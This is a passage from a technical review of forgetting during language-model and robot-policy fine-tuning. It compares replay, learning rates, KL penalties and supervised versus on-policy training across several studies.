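On mathematics, replay cut Qwen3-8B-Base's unrecovered loss from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised its final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. The model with replay reached lower peaks than the standard model, with an attained gain 6.1 points lower, but it kept far more of what it gained. The share of problems that improved without any detected decline rose from 6.5% to 24.3%.

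In two other cases, the models learned about the same amount with either method. On the puzzles, the gain was the same, but the model lost less than half as much of its old skill with replay. On mathematics with Llama, final accuracy was almost the same, but pass@64 was 15 points higher with replay. Slower learning therefore does not explain why replay preserved old skills.

The comparisons use the same number of gradient steps, but replay adds training examples to each step. In most settings, it adds one replayed answer for every two new ones, so each step takes more computation, although the model generates no extra answers.

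### When forgetting removes the signal

In Cryptarithm, the model must replace three letters with digits to make an addition correct. Before training, it solved 0.4% of the test puzzles when given one attempt and 22.4% when given 64. It could start learning only from these rare successes.

Standard GRPO largely stopped improving within 150 steps. As the model forgot how to solve puzzles it had sometimes solved, the share of training prompts that gave a learning signal fell rapidly to zero. At the end, pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so the model solved almost every puzzle either every time or never. All its groups would then have advantages of zero, so the gradient would be zero and the weights would not change at any learning rate. Replay could still train on old successes after the model had stopped producing them, and it brought accuracy to 58.6%.

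Standard GRPO nevertheless had the lower unrecovered loss, at 0.2 points compared with 1.7. Shen and colleagues attribute this to its having stopped learning early. The measure also barely reflects the loss that mattered here, that of the model's original skills. Initial accuracy was 0.4%, so losing all of those skills could add at most 0.4 points.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, studied problems with several correct solutions and found a similar trap. In their analysis, as one solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing and its expected contribution to the update approach zero. They stored one example of each distinct solution and replayed them equally often. This raised both accuracy and the variety of correct answers in models of three sizes, and more groups provided a signal.

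### The learning-rate sweep

Larger update steps could make a model more likely to lose a skill between two visits to a problem. Shen and colleagues tested learning rates from 0.0000006 to 0.000006 on mathematics. Standard GRPO collapsed at 0.000003 and 0.000006. With replay, training remained stable at these rates, and the higher rates let the model reach good accuracy sooner and finish above standard GRPO.

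They also tried a KL penalty, which discourages the model from diverging from its starting policy. The penalty did not reliably prevent collapse. At a learning rate of 0.000003, models trained with it gained less and lost more than models trained with replay at twice that rate. Such a penalty protects only what the starting model could already do, and it also hinders useful changes. On programming problems, where the starting models already had a high pass@64, a strong penalty preserved most of that coverage but sharply limited learning.

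The sweep shows that the highest usable learning rate depends on the training data, since replay raised it at least twofold. It is weaker evidence about whether a model trained at a lower rate retains more after learning the same amount. A collapsed run has lost its new skills as well as its old ones, so avoiding collapse is different from giving up some learning for better retention. The success of replay also doesn't prove that forgetting caused the collapse, because training on correct answers in every step would also restrain a model that was drifting for some other reason.

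Smaller steps should help somewhat even for the same amount of learning. Suppose that at a high learning rate, a problem's success rate falls from 20% to 0.1% between two visits. At a tenth of that rate, the same decline would take about ten visits. If the success rate fell by the same factor each time, it would be about 12% at the next visit, and a group of eight sampled answers would contain a correct one 63% of the time instead of 0.8%. Training could then correct the decline while there were still correct answers to reinforce.

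Qin and colleagues' results fit this reasoning, although they varied the time between visits to a problem rather than the learning rate. They brought back problems that a model had mastered, either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below that of problems reviewed immediately.

Shen and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task, but the sweep used only mathematics. They expect the changing data to affect larger models too, but note that greater capacity may reduce interference between skills. Training may therefore collapse at a different rate in larger models.

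### Other tests of the learning rate

Several 2026 studies also found that GRPO does worse when the learning rate is too high. In *Trust the Critic More* (2026), a rate of 0.000002 did better at step 100 than 0.000004 and about as well as 0.000001. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics with a constant learning rate. It improved until about step 200, but its reward then fell almost to zero by step 280. Lowering the rate during training avoided the collapse.

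A higher learning rate is not always harmful. Singh and colleagues, who normally trained at a learning rate of 0.000001, tested a method that picks problems the model is predicted to solve about half the time. The method beat standard GRPO by 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points on two small models, but standard GRPO came within half a point of it when they doubled the initial learning rate.

In a smaller test on school mathematics, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared three rates for 80 steps:

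| Learning rate | Accuracy at step 80 | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 37.2% | fell from 47.8% at step 30 |
| 0.00001 | 52.6% | best final result |
| 0.000003 | 45.4% | still rising |

The model trained at the lowest learning rate avoided the decline but had not finished learning, so this test cannot show whether it would have remained more stable than the others once it reached 52.6%.

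The threshold also varies between experiments. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* tuned the learning rate for four starting models trained with AdamW. The best constant rates ranged from about 0.0000014 to 0.000004, and the highest is above the rate at which Shen and colleagues' standard runs collapsed. The two sets of rates are not directly comparable, because the runs in *The Ephemeral Cost* included a weak KL penalty and used 1,024 answers per step.

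At the best learning rates, these models forgot little. The average score on six tasks outside mathematics rose by 0.70 points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 0.37 for Qwen3-4B. These results are consistent with Shen and colleagues' findings, because an average over other tasks would not reveal the loss of individual mathematics problems. Across the sweeps, divergence from the starting policy was a better indicator of forgetting than the learning rate.

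None of these tests compares learning rates after models have learned the same amount. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) did so in supervised training, where small models pretrained on English learned Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but each further reduction helped less, while the number of steps kept rising in inverse proportion to the rate. With replay, the models could learn at a high rate with little forgetting. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), also in supervised training, measured how fast models stopped using old rules at three learning rates. The three curves coincided when plotted against steps multiplied by learning rate, so in that range a lower rate only delayed the change in behaviour. Neither experiment included the loss of signal that can make forgetting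 permanent in GRPO.

### Forgetting or too much training

Other researchers have confirmed that models lose skills during this kind of training. Qin and colleagues saw accuracy level off after about 100 steps of GRPO, while the number of previously solved problems that the model got wrong kept rising. Their remedy, ReMind, puts mastered problems back into training and has the model write new answers to them. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks with images and text rose from 60.25% to 64.06%, although the reintroduced problems made up only about 2% of training prompts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that long training on hard problems can make models forget easy ones (*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*).

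Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a different explanation for the loss of rarely solved problems. They argue that most updates go to problems the model can already solve within many attempts, and that these updates cannot make more problems solvable but keep concentrating probability on the answers the model already prefers. Between the 5th and 20th passes through a mathematics dataset, pass@1 on two test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems where every sampled answer was wrong, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the starting model's.

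Both explanations can be true, since updates that make one answer more dominant can also damage others. But they suggest different uses of the learning rate. Lowering the rate or stopping after the fifth pass would preserve rare skills with little loss of accuracy if the late updates add almost none, but would also give up useful progress if the model is still learning, as in Cryptarithm with replay.

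Researchers also disagree about what happens in a collapse. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, found that collapse coincides with a sharp rise in entropy, the randomness of the model's choices. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, instead trace late collapse to probability concentrating on a single strategy. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) studies a fall in entropy, and warns that a run with replay may seem to collapse later only because it learns more slowly. It therefore compares runs at equal training scores. Slower learning probably does not explain the stability Shen and colleagues observed, because their replay runs at high learning rates reached good accuracy earlier than standard GRPO did.

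## Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning: the data or the learning rate

Language models can lose skills during reinforcement learning, but several studies have found that they lose far more during supervised fine-tuning. One explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own current answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses answers from another source. Another is that researchers ran supervised fine-tuning with too high a learning rate.

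### The case for on-policy data

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing a program to call and filling in its inputs). They also trained a robot policy. For each task they trained many models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The supervised runs on language models used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and batches of 16 to 128 examples. *RL's Razor* compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities that each method reached, so its result does not depend on a single learning rate.

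Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning lost old abilities as the new skill improved, most sharply on mathematics. On chemistry and tool use, it preserved some old abilities while new-task scores were moderate, but these deteriorated quickly as the scores rose further.

Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO for the language models. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO also learns from wrong answers. To separate the effect of learning from wrong answers from the effect of the data's source, they tested two other methods on the chemistry questions. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other used both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. GRPO's advantage therefore seemed to come from training on the model's own answers.

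An invented example shows why the source of the training data could matter. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 30% of the time, correctly in a second wording 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 60%. If it trains only on its own correct answers and learns to reproduce them in the same proportions, it will use the first wording 75% of the time and the second 25%. Its KL divergence from the original model is then 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If it instead learns to imitate a teacher that always uses the second wording, it will also always be right, but the divergence will be 2.30.

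Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. The proof treats each round of training as a nearly complete fit to the model's own correct answers, and it assumes a class of policies that does not generally include neural networks. If each answer has its own adjustable score, however, ordinary gradient steps raise the score of the more common correct wording faster than that of the rarer one, so the final split would be more uneven than 75 to 25.

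### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues also built a test small enough to repeat thousands of times. They first trained a network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured its accuracy on the clothing. For each method they tried 15 learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.001 and collected about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints.

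Forgetting followed a single curve when they plotted it against this quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{old}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{new}(\cdot|x))\right]$$

It is the average KL divergence on inputs from the new task, with the old and new policies swapped relative to the formula in the first section. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the quadratic function explained 71%.

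One set of supervised runs labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The original network spread its answers over all the correct labels, so learning this convention changed its outputs a lot, even in small steps. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated, for each image, the label probabilities closest to the original network's that still gave only correct labels. Supervised training on labels drawn from these probabilities gave a better trade-off than reinforcement learning.

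This result supports the data explanation. Supervised training forgot less than reinforcement learning when its labels suited the network, and with arbitrary labels it did worse even though the sweep covered a 300-fold range of learning rates. But the ideal labels are easy to calculate only because there are ten of them, and nobody can list every correct answer to a language model's prompt.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, show in theory how learning an arbitrary wording convention can lead to wrong answers. In their model, each answer has several equivalent wordings, and the policy outputs the highest-scoring wording. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.2 on an old prompt. If imitating a teacher adds 0.5 to one wording of the wrong answer and only 0.1 to the best wording of the right one, the wrong answer wins by 0.2. Reinforcement learning that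 rewards all correct wordings equally creates no preference among wordings if the policy starts without one.

Liang and colleagues prove that, if the model starts out perfect, reinforcement learning makes no errors on the old task while supervised training makes some, even when every demonstration is correct. The proof requires the teacher to favor one answer over the other. The guaranteed error depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so training at a tenth of the rate for ten times as many steps gives the same guarantee. The proof covers only a limited amount of training and uses exact average updates, which leave out the noise that a lower learning rate can reduce.

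### When a low learning rate missed the target

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. A larger Llama model generated the demonstrations. On general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised it by 14.6 points without lowering its scores on other tasks.

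They also tested whether a lower learning rate would close the gap, by fine-tuning the model on correct answers it had generated before training. A learning rate of 0.0001 led to high scores on the target task but severe forgetting. At 0.00001 the model forgot less but scored lower on the target task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. A rate between these two, which were tenfold apart, might have done better. Smaller batches might also have helped, since the paper's usual batches of 64 or 128 examples allow few updates per pass.

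Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with bell-shaped distributions. The supervised learner forgot at a learning rate of 0.15 and failed to learn the new task at 0.01, the rate at which the reinforcement learner succeeded. Each run stopped after at most 1,000 steps, so the supervised learner may have needed more steps at 0.01. The reinforcement learner also began to forget when the new task was farther from what it already knew.

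Changing the data had a clearer effect. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass, it scored at least as high after supervised training as it had with outside demonstrations, and it forgot little or nothing. The paper lists one default learning rate for each model, so the improvement probably came from the newer answers rather than a lower learning rate.

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52, which explains about 27% of the variation. GRPO had by far the lowest divergence and the least forgetting, but among the supervised runs, higher divergence did not reliably mean more forgetting. A small Llama model fine-tuned on its own general-knowledge answers had a divergence of 39 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Fine-tuning it on the larger model's answers instead gave a higher divergence of 48 but a smaller loss of 28.9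 points.

### Supervised fine-tuning with smaller steps

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the reported forgetting came from the choice of learning rate and batch size. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B on tool use, first with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64, and then separately with a rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16. The model trained at the lower rate scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, which is one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more on old abilities. Both models improved by at least 25 points, so the lower-rate model did not retain more simply because it learned less.

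The reinforcement-learning model's learning rate was a fifth of the supervised model's, but it took four times as many steps because its batches were smaller. Its learning rates therefore added up to 80% of the supervised model's over training. That difference is too small to explain why it lost 1.4 points of old ability while the supervised model lost 10.7. Joshi and colleagues also found no noticeable difference in how far the weights moved between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. Smaller steps may have reduced forgetting by avoiding damaging overshoots, as the bounds with squared learning rates suggested, or by leading to a different solution.

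In the next experiment, the model trained on science (the chemistry questions) and then on tool use. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 32 throughout, it learned tool use but lost much of its science skill. With the rate lowered to 0.00001 and the batch size to 16 for the tool-use phase only, it learned both and kept its general abilities. It retained about as much as a model trained by self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the main on-policy comparison. In SDFT, the model writes an answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model, which also sees the demonstration, supplies the target probabilities for each token.

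Across seven learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001, forgetting increased with the rate, while new-task scores improved only up to a point. On science and tool use, rates that came within 3 points of the best new-task score could still lower scores on other tasks by more than 12 points. SDFT tolerated a wider range of rates, but it also forgot at the highest ones.

The table gives the largest gain each method achieved while losing no more than 3 points on old abilities.

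| New task | Supervised fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| US bar exam | 7.3 | 18.5 |

On the bar exam, supervised fine-tuning gained as much as 23.3 points but lost 9.9 elsewhere in doing so. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting there mainly by reducing learning, so the on-policy method had a real advantage. Joshi and colleagues also found that three passes through the science data at a low rate did not fully match the gains from two passes at a higher rate. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that extra passes do not make up for a low rate.

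Joshi and colleagues also reran four comparisons from Chen and colleagues, including GRPO. Each cell shows the gain on the new task, then the average change on old tasks.

| Model and new task | Supervised, high rate | Supervised, lower rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
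| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting in all four cases and improved new learning in both general-knowledge cases. On general knowledge, the 8B model did as well as with GRPO, while the 1B model learned less and forgot more. On instructions, the 8B model gained less than with GRPO but kept about as much, and the 1B model gained more but forgot more. Each comparison used only one GRPO setting, so further tuning might have improved GRPO's results.

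The learning rate behind Chen and colleagues' original results for the 8B model is unclear. Their appendix lists 0.000005, but Joshi and colleagues took 0.00005 from the released training script and reproduced the severe forgetting with it. When Joshi and colleagues ran supervised training on instructions at 0.000005, with smaller batches, the model lost only 1.6 points. The higher rate therefore seems more likely to have produced the published results.

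Some of the lost performance may reflect a failure to write answers in a usable form rather than lost knowledge. At the highest learning rate, Joshi and colleagues' Qwen models dropped by about 20 to 49 points on tests that required free text, such as programming, but only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer choices.

### Five tasks on which reinforcement learning forgets

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests had used tasks too familiar to the models. They chose five datasets released between May and October 2025 that combine images and text: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. They then trained Qwen3-VL models on these datasets one after another. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is the average fall on the first four tasks,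 calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Average score just after each task | Final average | Average fall on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 13.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 8.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 17.7 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 3.0 |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that works with the probabilities of whole answers. The model learned the tasks better with GSPO than with GRPO but also forgot more. With both methods it forgot considerably less than with supervised fine-tuning. Its average on eleven other tests fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with supervised fine-tuning. These results are consistent with the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they contradict the idea that it avoids forgetting altogether.

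Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty fails because it measures changes on the new task, whereas forgetting depends on changes on the old one. They prove that

$$|\text{old-task reward before}-\text{old-task reward after}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

Here *B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token on old-task prompts, measured on text that the old policy wrote. The proof has four steps:

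1. For one prompt, the expected reward can change by at most *B* times the total variation distance between the old and new policies. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of answers.
2. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between their answers.
3. The limit also holds on average over prompts, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.
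4. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences for its tokens, which is *H* times their average.

If answers have 100 tokens and the reward is 0 or 1, an average KL divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the change in the success rate to 10 percentage points. At 0.02 per token the limit is 100 points, which any change satisfies. Halving a small step quarters its KL divergence and therefore halves the bound for that step.

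The two-weight example shows why the choice of prompts matters. If its outputs are the means of normal distributions with a variance of 1, full training in B produces a KL divergence of 1.28 on B's input and 0.46 on A's. If the two inputs shared no features, the same change in B would not affect the output on A's input. Divergence on the new task can therefore predict forgetting only while the overlap between the tasks stays similar, as it did in Shenfeld and colleagues' digit test, which used a single pair of tasks.

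In practice, the penalty on new-task data reduced forgetting in both the 4B and 2B models. It raised the 4B model's final average by 3.7 points, but it hindered new learning in the 2B model so much that its final average fell by 2.0 points.

Luo and colleagues' method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), needs no old data. It penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, using this movement as a substitute for Fisher information. CPO learned new tasks about as well as GSPO and retained far more. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen weights gave a final average of only 56.2, so the choice of weights mattered. The main results do not compare learning rates, so they do not show how much a lower rate would have helped GRPO or GSPO.

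### Adjusting the learning rate to the loss

A fixed low learning rate slows all of training, although some steps may cause more forgetting than others. FINCH, the schedule in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, lowers the learning rate when the current loss is high.

Its derivation first bounds the rise in old-task loss during one step by the largest change in the log-probability of any old answer. If the network's slopes and curvatures are bounded, a step with learning rate *a* and gradient *g* on the new data changes that log-probability by at most a constant times *a*‖*g*‖ plus another constant times *a*²‖*g*‖².

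The remaining task is to relate the gradient to the loss. The gradient depends on the difference between the model's output probabilities and the target probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, this difference is at most a constant times the square root of their KL divergence, which cannot exceed the loss *L*. Substituting this into the earlier limit gives

$$\text{forgetting per step}\le C_1\,a\sqrt{L}+C_2\,a^2L$$

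If *a* equals a constant κ divided by √*L*, the first term is the same at every step. For example, the learning rate rises fourfold when the loss falls from 4 to 0.25. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate at 0.00005.

Making the first term equal across steps minimizes the sum of its squares for a given total, though it does not by itself reduce that total. If *a*√*L* is 3 in one step and 1 in the next, the total is 4 and the squares add up to 10. If it is 2 in each step, the total is still 4, but the squares add up to 8. In theory, the schedule can therefore reduce the bound without reducing the sum of *a*√*L* over training. The derivation assumes plain SGD, whereas the experiments used AdamW.

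The experiments covered chemistry questions, instructions in Galician and facts about invented authors. The table shows accuracy on those facts and the average change on four general tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general tests | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
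| Fixed small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Across all three tasks and both models, FINCH reduced total forgetting by 93% compared with standard fine-tuning. On the invented facts, it learned as much as standard fine-tuning, so slower learning cannot explain its better retention. Fine-tuning at the small fixed learning rate retained almost as much as FINCH but learned far less.

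The comparison put the standard runs at a disadvantage, however, because the researchers chose each baseline's checkpoint only for its new-task score, not for retention. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that an intermediate learning rate might have preserved much more of the earlier performance for a small loss in new-task accuracy. Even so, FINCH avoided severe forgetting while training on outside demonstrations with an unchanged objective, so off-policy data did not make such forgetting unavoidable.

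On-policy training would struggle with these facts, because the model would hardly ever guess a correct answer to reinforce.

### Where the findings conflict

The results conflict most directly on supervised training with the chemistry questions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters reached high accuracy only by losing much of their general ability. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7B model with a learning rate of 0.00003 and batches of 16, and it gained 34.6 points on the questions while losing 1.4 points on general ability. Shenfeld and colleagues included the same combination in their sweep for the 3B model, so failing to try a suitable setting does not obviously explain the difference. The demonstrations or the way each team measured old abilities may explain it.

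Chen and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning typically needs a high learning rate to reach a high target score, whereas Joshi and colleagues got a higher general-knowledge score from the 8B model with a lower rate. But Joshi and colleagues also used smaller batches and trained their model to imitate a larger model's answers instead of its own. Their bar exam results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' conclusion.

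The results on reinforcement learning conflict partly because the studies differ in scope. Shenfeld and Chen and their colleagues trained on one new task and tested abilities the model already had. Luo and colleagues trained on five tasks in a row and tested skills the model had just learned. The drop in scores on their eleven other tests is harder to reconcile with the earlier results, although the four extra rounds of training may explain it.

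A decisive experiment would use the same starting model and prompts for every run. It would test each of three sources of answers (outside demonstrations, the model's own answers from the start of each pass, and its own current answers) across the same range of learning rates and batch sizes. Researchers would train each run until it reached a set score on the new task, then compare old abilities and the KL divergence on both old and new prompts. They would choose the settings on one set of test questions and report results on another.

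If training on outside demonstrations at the best learning rate preserved as much of the model's earlier ability as training on its own answers, the learning rate would explain the reported gap. The data would explain any gap that remained in favor of the model's own answers. The experiment should include tasks like the bar exam, because on science and tool use a well-chosen learning rate already left almost no gap between supervised fine-tuning and SDFT.

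## Robot policies trained on a sequence of tasks

In early experiments on forgetting in robots, small networks that started from random weights forgot almost everything. Some recent papers report almost no forgetting in large pretrained models. The two groups of experiments differ in network size and pretraining, but also in training data, learning rate and which weights are updated.

### Ten tasks for a simulated arm

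*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) used ten tasks for a simulated robot arm in a fixed order, including closing a faucet, pushing an object around a wall and unplugging a peg. The agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) and went through the sequence twice, with a million steps per task. The researchers emptied its replay buffer whenever the task changed. The policy network had four layers of 256 units, plus a separate output layer for each task because the observations did not identify the task.

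The first column of results is the final success rate plus the forgetting score, which equals the average success rate right after training on each task.

| Method | Success straight after each task | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
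| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all past experience | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

Plain training learned the tasks well and then lost nearly all of them. EWC's initial success was 0.16 lower than plain training's, but its final success was 0.55 higher, so it did much more than slow the agent's learning. The replay agent's low forgetting score is misleading because the agent had learned very little. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that replay hindered the value network, which the other protective methods in the table did not constrain. PackNet avoided the trade-off between learning new tasks and retaining old ones, as it did on the Doom tasks, but it needs to know the length of the sequence in advance.

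Returning to a task did not help the agents. Under plain training, forward transfer fell from 0.32 in the first round to 0.08 when the same tasks were repeated. The agents started each return with a new output layer, an empty replay buffer and 10,000 random actions, which may explain part of the decline. Loss of plasticity is another possible cause.

Wołczyk and colleagues tried four learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.001 and used the highest for every method. They chose it because it gave plain training the best average success at the end of each task, a criterion that ignores forgetting. The forgetting score of 0.73 was therefore measured at a rate chosen for how well the agent learned new tasks. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) reports that the original tasks had problems in their reward functions, which a later version fixed.

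### Vision-language-action models and low-rank adaptation

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put carrot on plate", and outputs the robot's next movements. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate robot demonstrations. The models in this section have about 3 to 7 billion weights, compared with a few hundred thousand in a network like the one in *Continual World*.

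Updating so many weights is expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two much smaller matrices whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a matrix $W_0$ with *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is a *d* × *r* matrix and *A* is an *r* × *k* matrix, where the rank *r* is small. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 32 means training 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% as many. After training, developers can merge *BA* into the original weights.

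LoRA limits the number of independent directions in which a matrix can change, but changes in those directions can still overwrite old knowledge. In the two-weight example, training in context B makes only a rank-one change, moving the weights along a single direction, yet it erases what the agent learned in context A.

The same learning rate also changes the weights by different amounts in LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA training usually starts with *B* at zero and *A* at small random values. Adam's first step then moves each entry of *B* by about the learning rate *a*. An entry of *BA* is a sum of *r* products, so if *A*'s entries have a typical size of 0.01 and *r* is 32, the entry changes by about √32 × 0.01*a*, or 0.06*a*. Full fine-tuning would move the same weight by about *a*, nearly 18 times as far. This ratio changes as *B* grows.

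### Plain sequential training on LIBERO

Hu and colleagues applied this kind of training to LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion weights, on five tasks in turn, using GRPO and LoRA. The robot attempted each spatial task 10,240 times and received a reward only for success. It had no access to earlier tasks while it learned a new one.

The table gives success rates on the spatial tasks, in which the robot picks up a bowl from various places and puts it on a plate. Forgetting is negative backward transfer, in percentage points.

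| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success on five unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9% | – | 51.5% |
| Plain sequential training | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| EWC | 66.1% | 0.7 | 52.6% |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.2% | 0.6 | 49.2% |
| Separate LoRA matrices for each task | 79.6% | 0.0 | 51.5% |
| Layer-specific learning rates | 69.9% | −0.6 | 56.1% |
| Partial merging of each update (RETAIN) | 66.0% | 2.9 | 53.7% |
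| All five tasks at once | 85.8% | – | 51.2% |

Plain training forgot almost nothing and learned more than the other sequential methods, so its low forgetting score was not due to weak learning. Because there was almost no forgetting to prevent, EWC only limited learning. On LIBERO's object and long-horizon tasks, plain training again had the highest final success of the sequential methods, with forgetting of 1.0 and −2.4 points respectively.

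Hu and colleagues repeated plain training with different camera positions, lighting, robot positions, task orders, models and simulators. Forgetting stayed below 2 points each time. However, they chose tasks on which the model's initial success was neither near zero nor near its maximum, so every sequence began with a model that could already do part of the job. The spatial tasks are also very similar, so progress on one may help with the others. The results are therefore more about improving existing skills than learning unfamiliar ones.

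The method with layer-specific learning rates comes closest to a test of the learning rate's effect. It used 0.000004 for the vision-language layers and 0.00004 for the layers that produce actions, whereas plain training used 0.00002 throughout. The lower rate is meant to preserve general knowledge while the action layers adapt. On the spatial tasks, the method roughly halved the improvement, from 24.3 points to 13.0, and the difference in forgetting was within the margin of error. These results don't isolate the effect of slowing the vision-language layers, because the method also doubled the rate for the action layers. The researchers also did not train it for longer to see whether it would catch up.

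### Removing one ingredient at a time

To find out why plain training forgot so little, Hu and colleagues replaced one part of the setup at a time on the spatial tasks. They replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on 432 demonstrations, the large model with a network of 12 million weights, or LoRA with updates to all the weights. The small network had trained on only 30 demonstrations beforehand, so switching to it removed large-scale pretraining as well as size.

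The third column gives bounds on the average success rate over the first four tasks, with each task measured right after training on it. The bounds follow from the final average and the forgetting score, because every success rate must lie between 0 and 100%.

| Version | Success before training | Success straight after each task | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9% | at least 77% | 81.2% | 0.3 |
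| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.9% | at least 91% | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| Small network | 66.8% | at most 28% | 13.1% | 11.4 |
| Without LoRA | 56.9% | at most 50% | 7.3% | 40.9 |

Only the supervised model clearly learned each task and then forgot it. This agrees with the language-model studies that favour on-policy data, but one supervised setting is not enough to settle the dispute over learning rates. The small network got worse at tasks while training on them, so its forgetting score of 11.4 is low because it had little skill left to lose. Training without LoRA also went badly from the start, with success on each later task falling by an average of 50 points before training on that task began.

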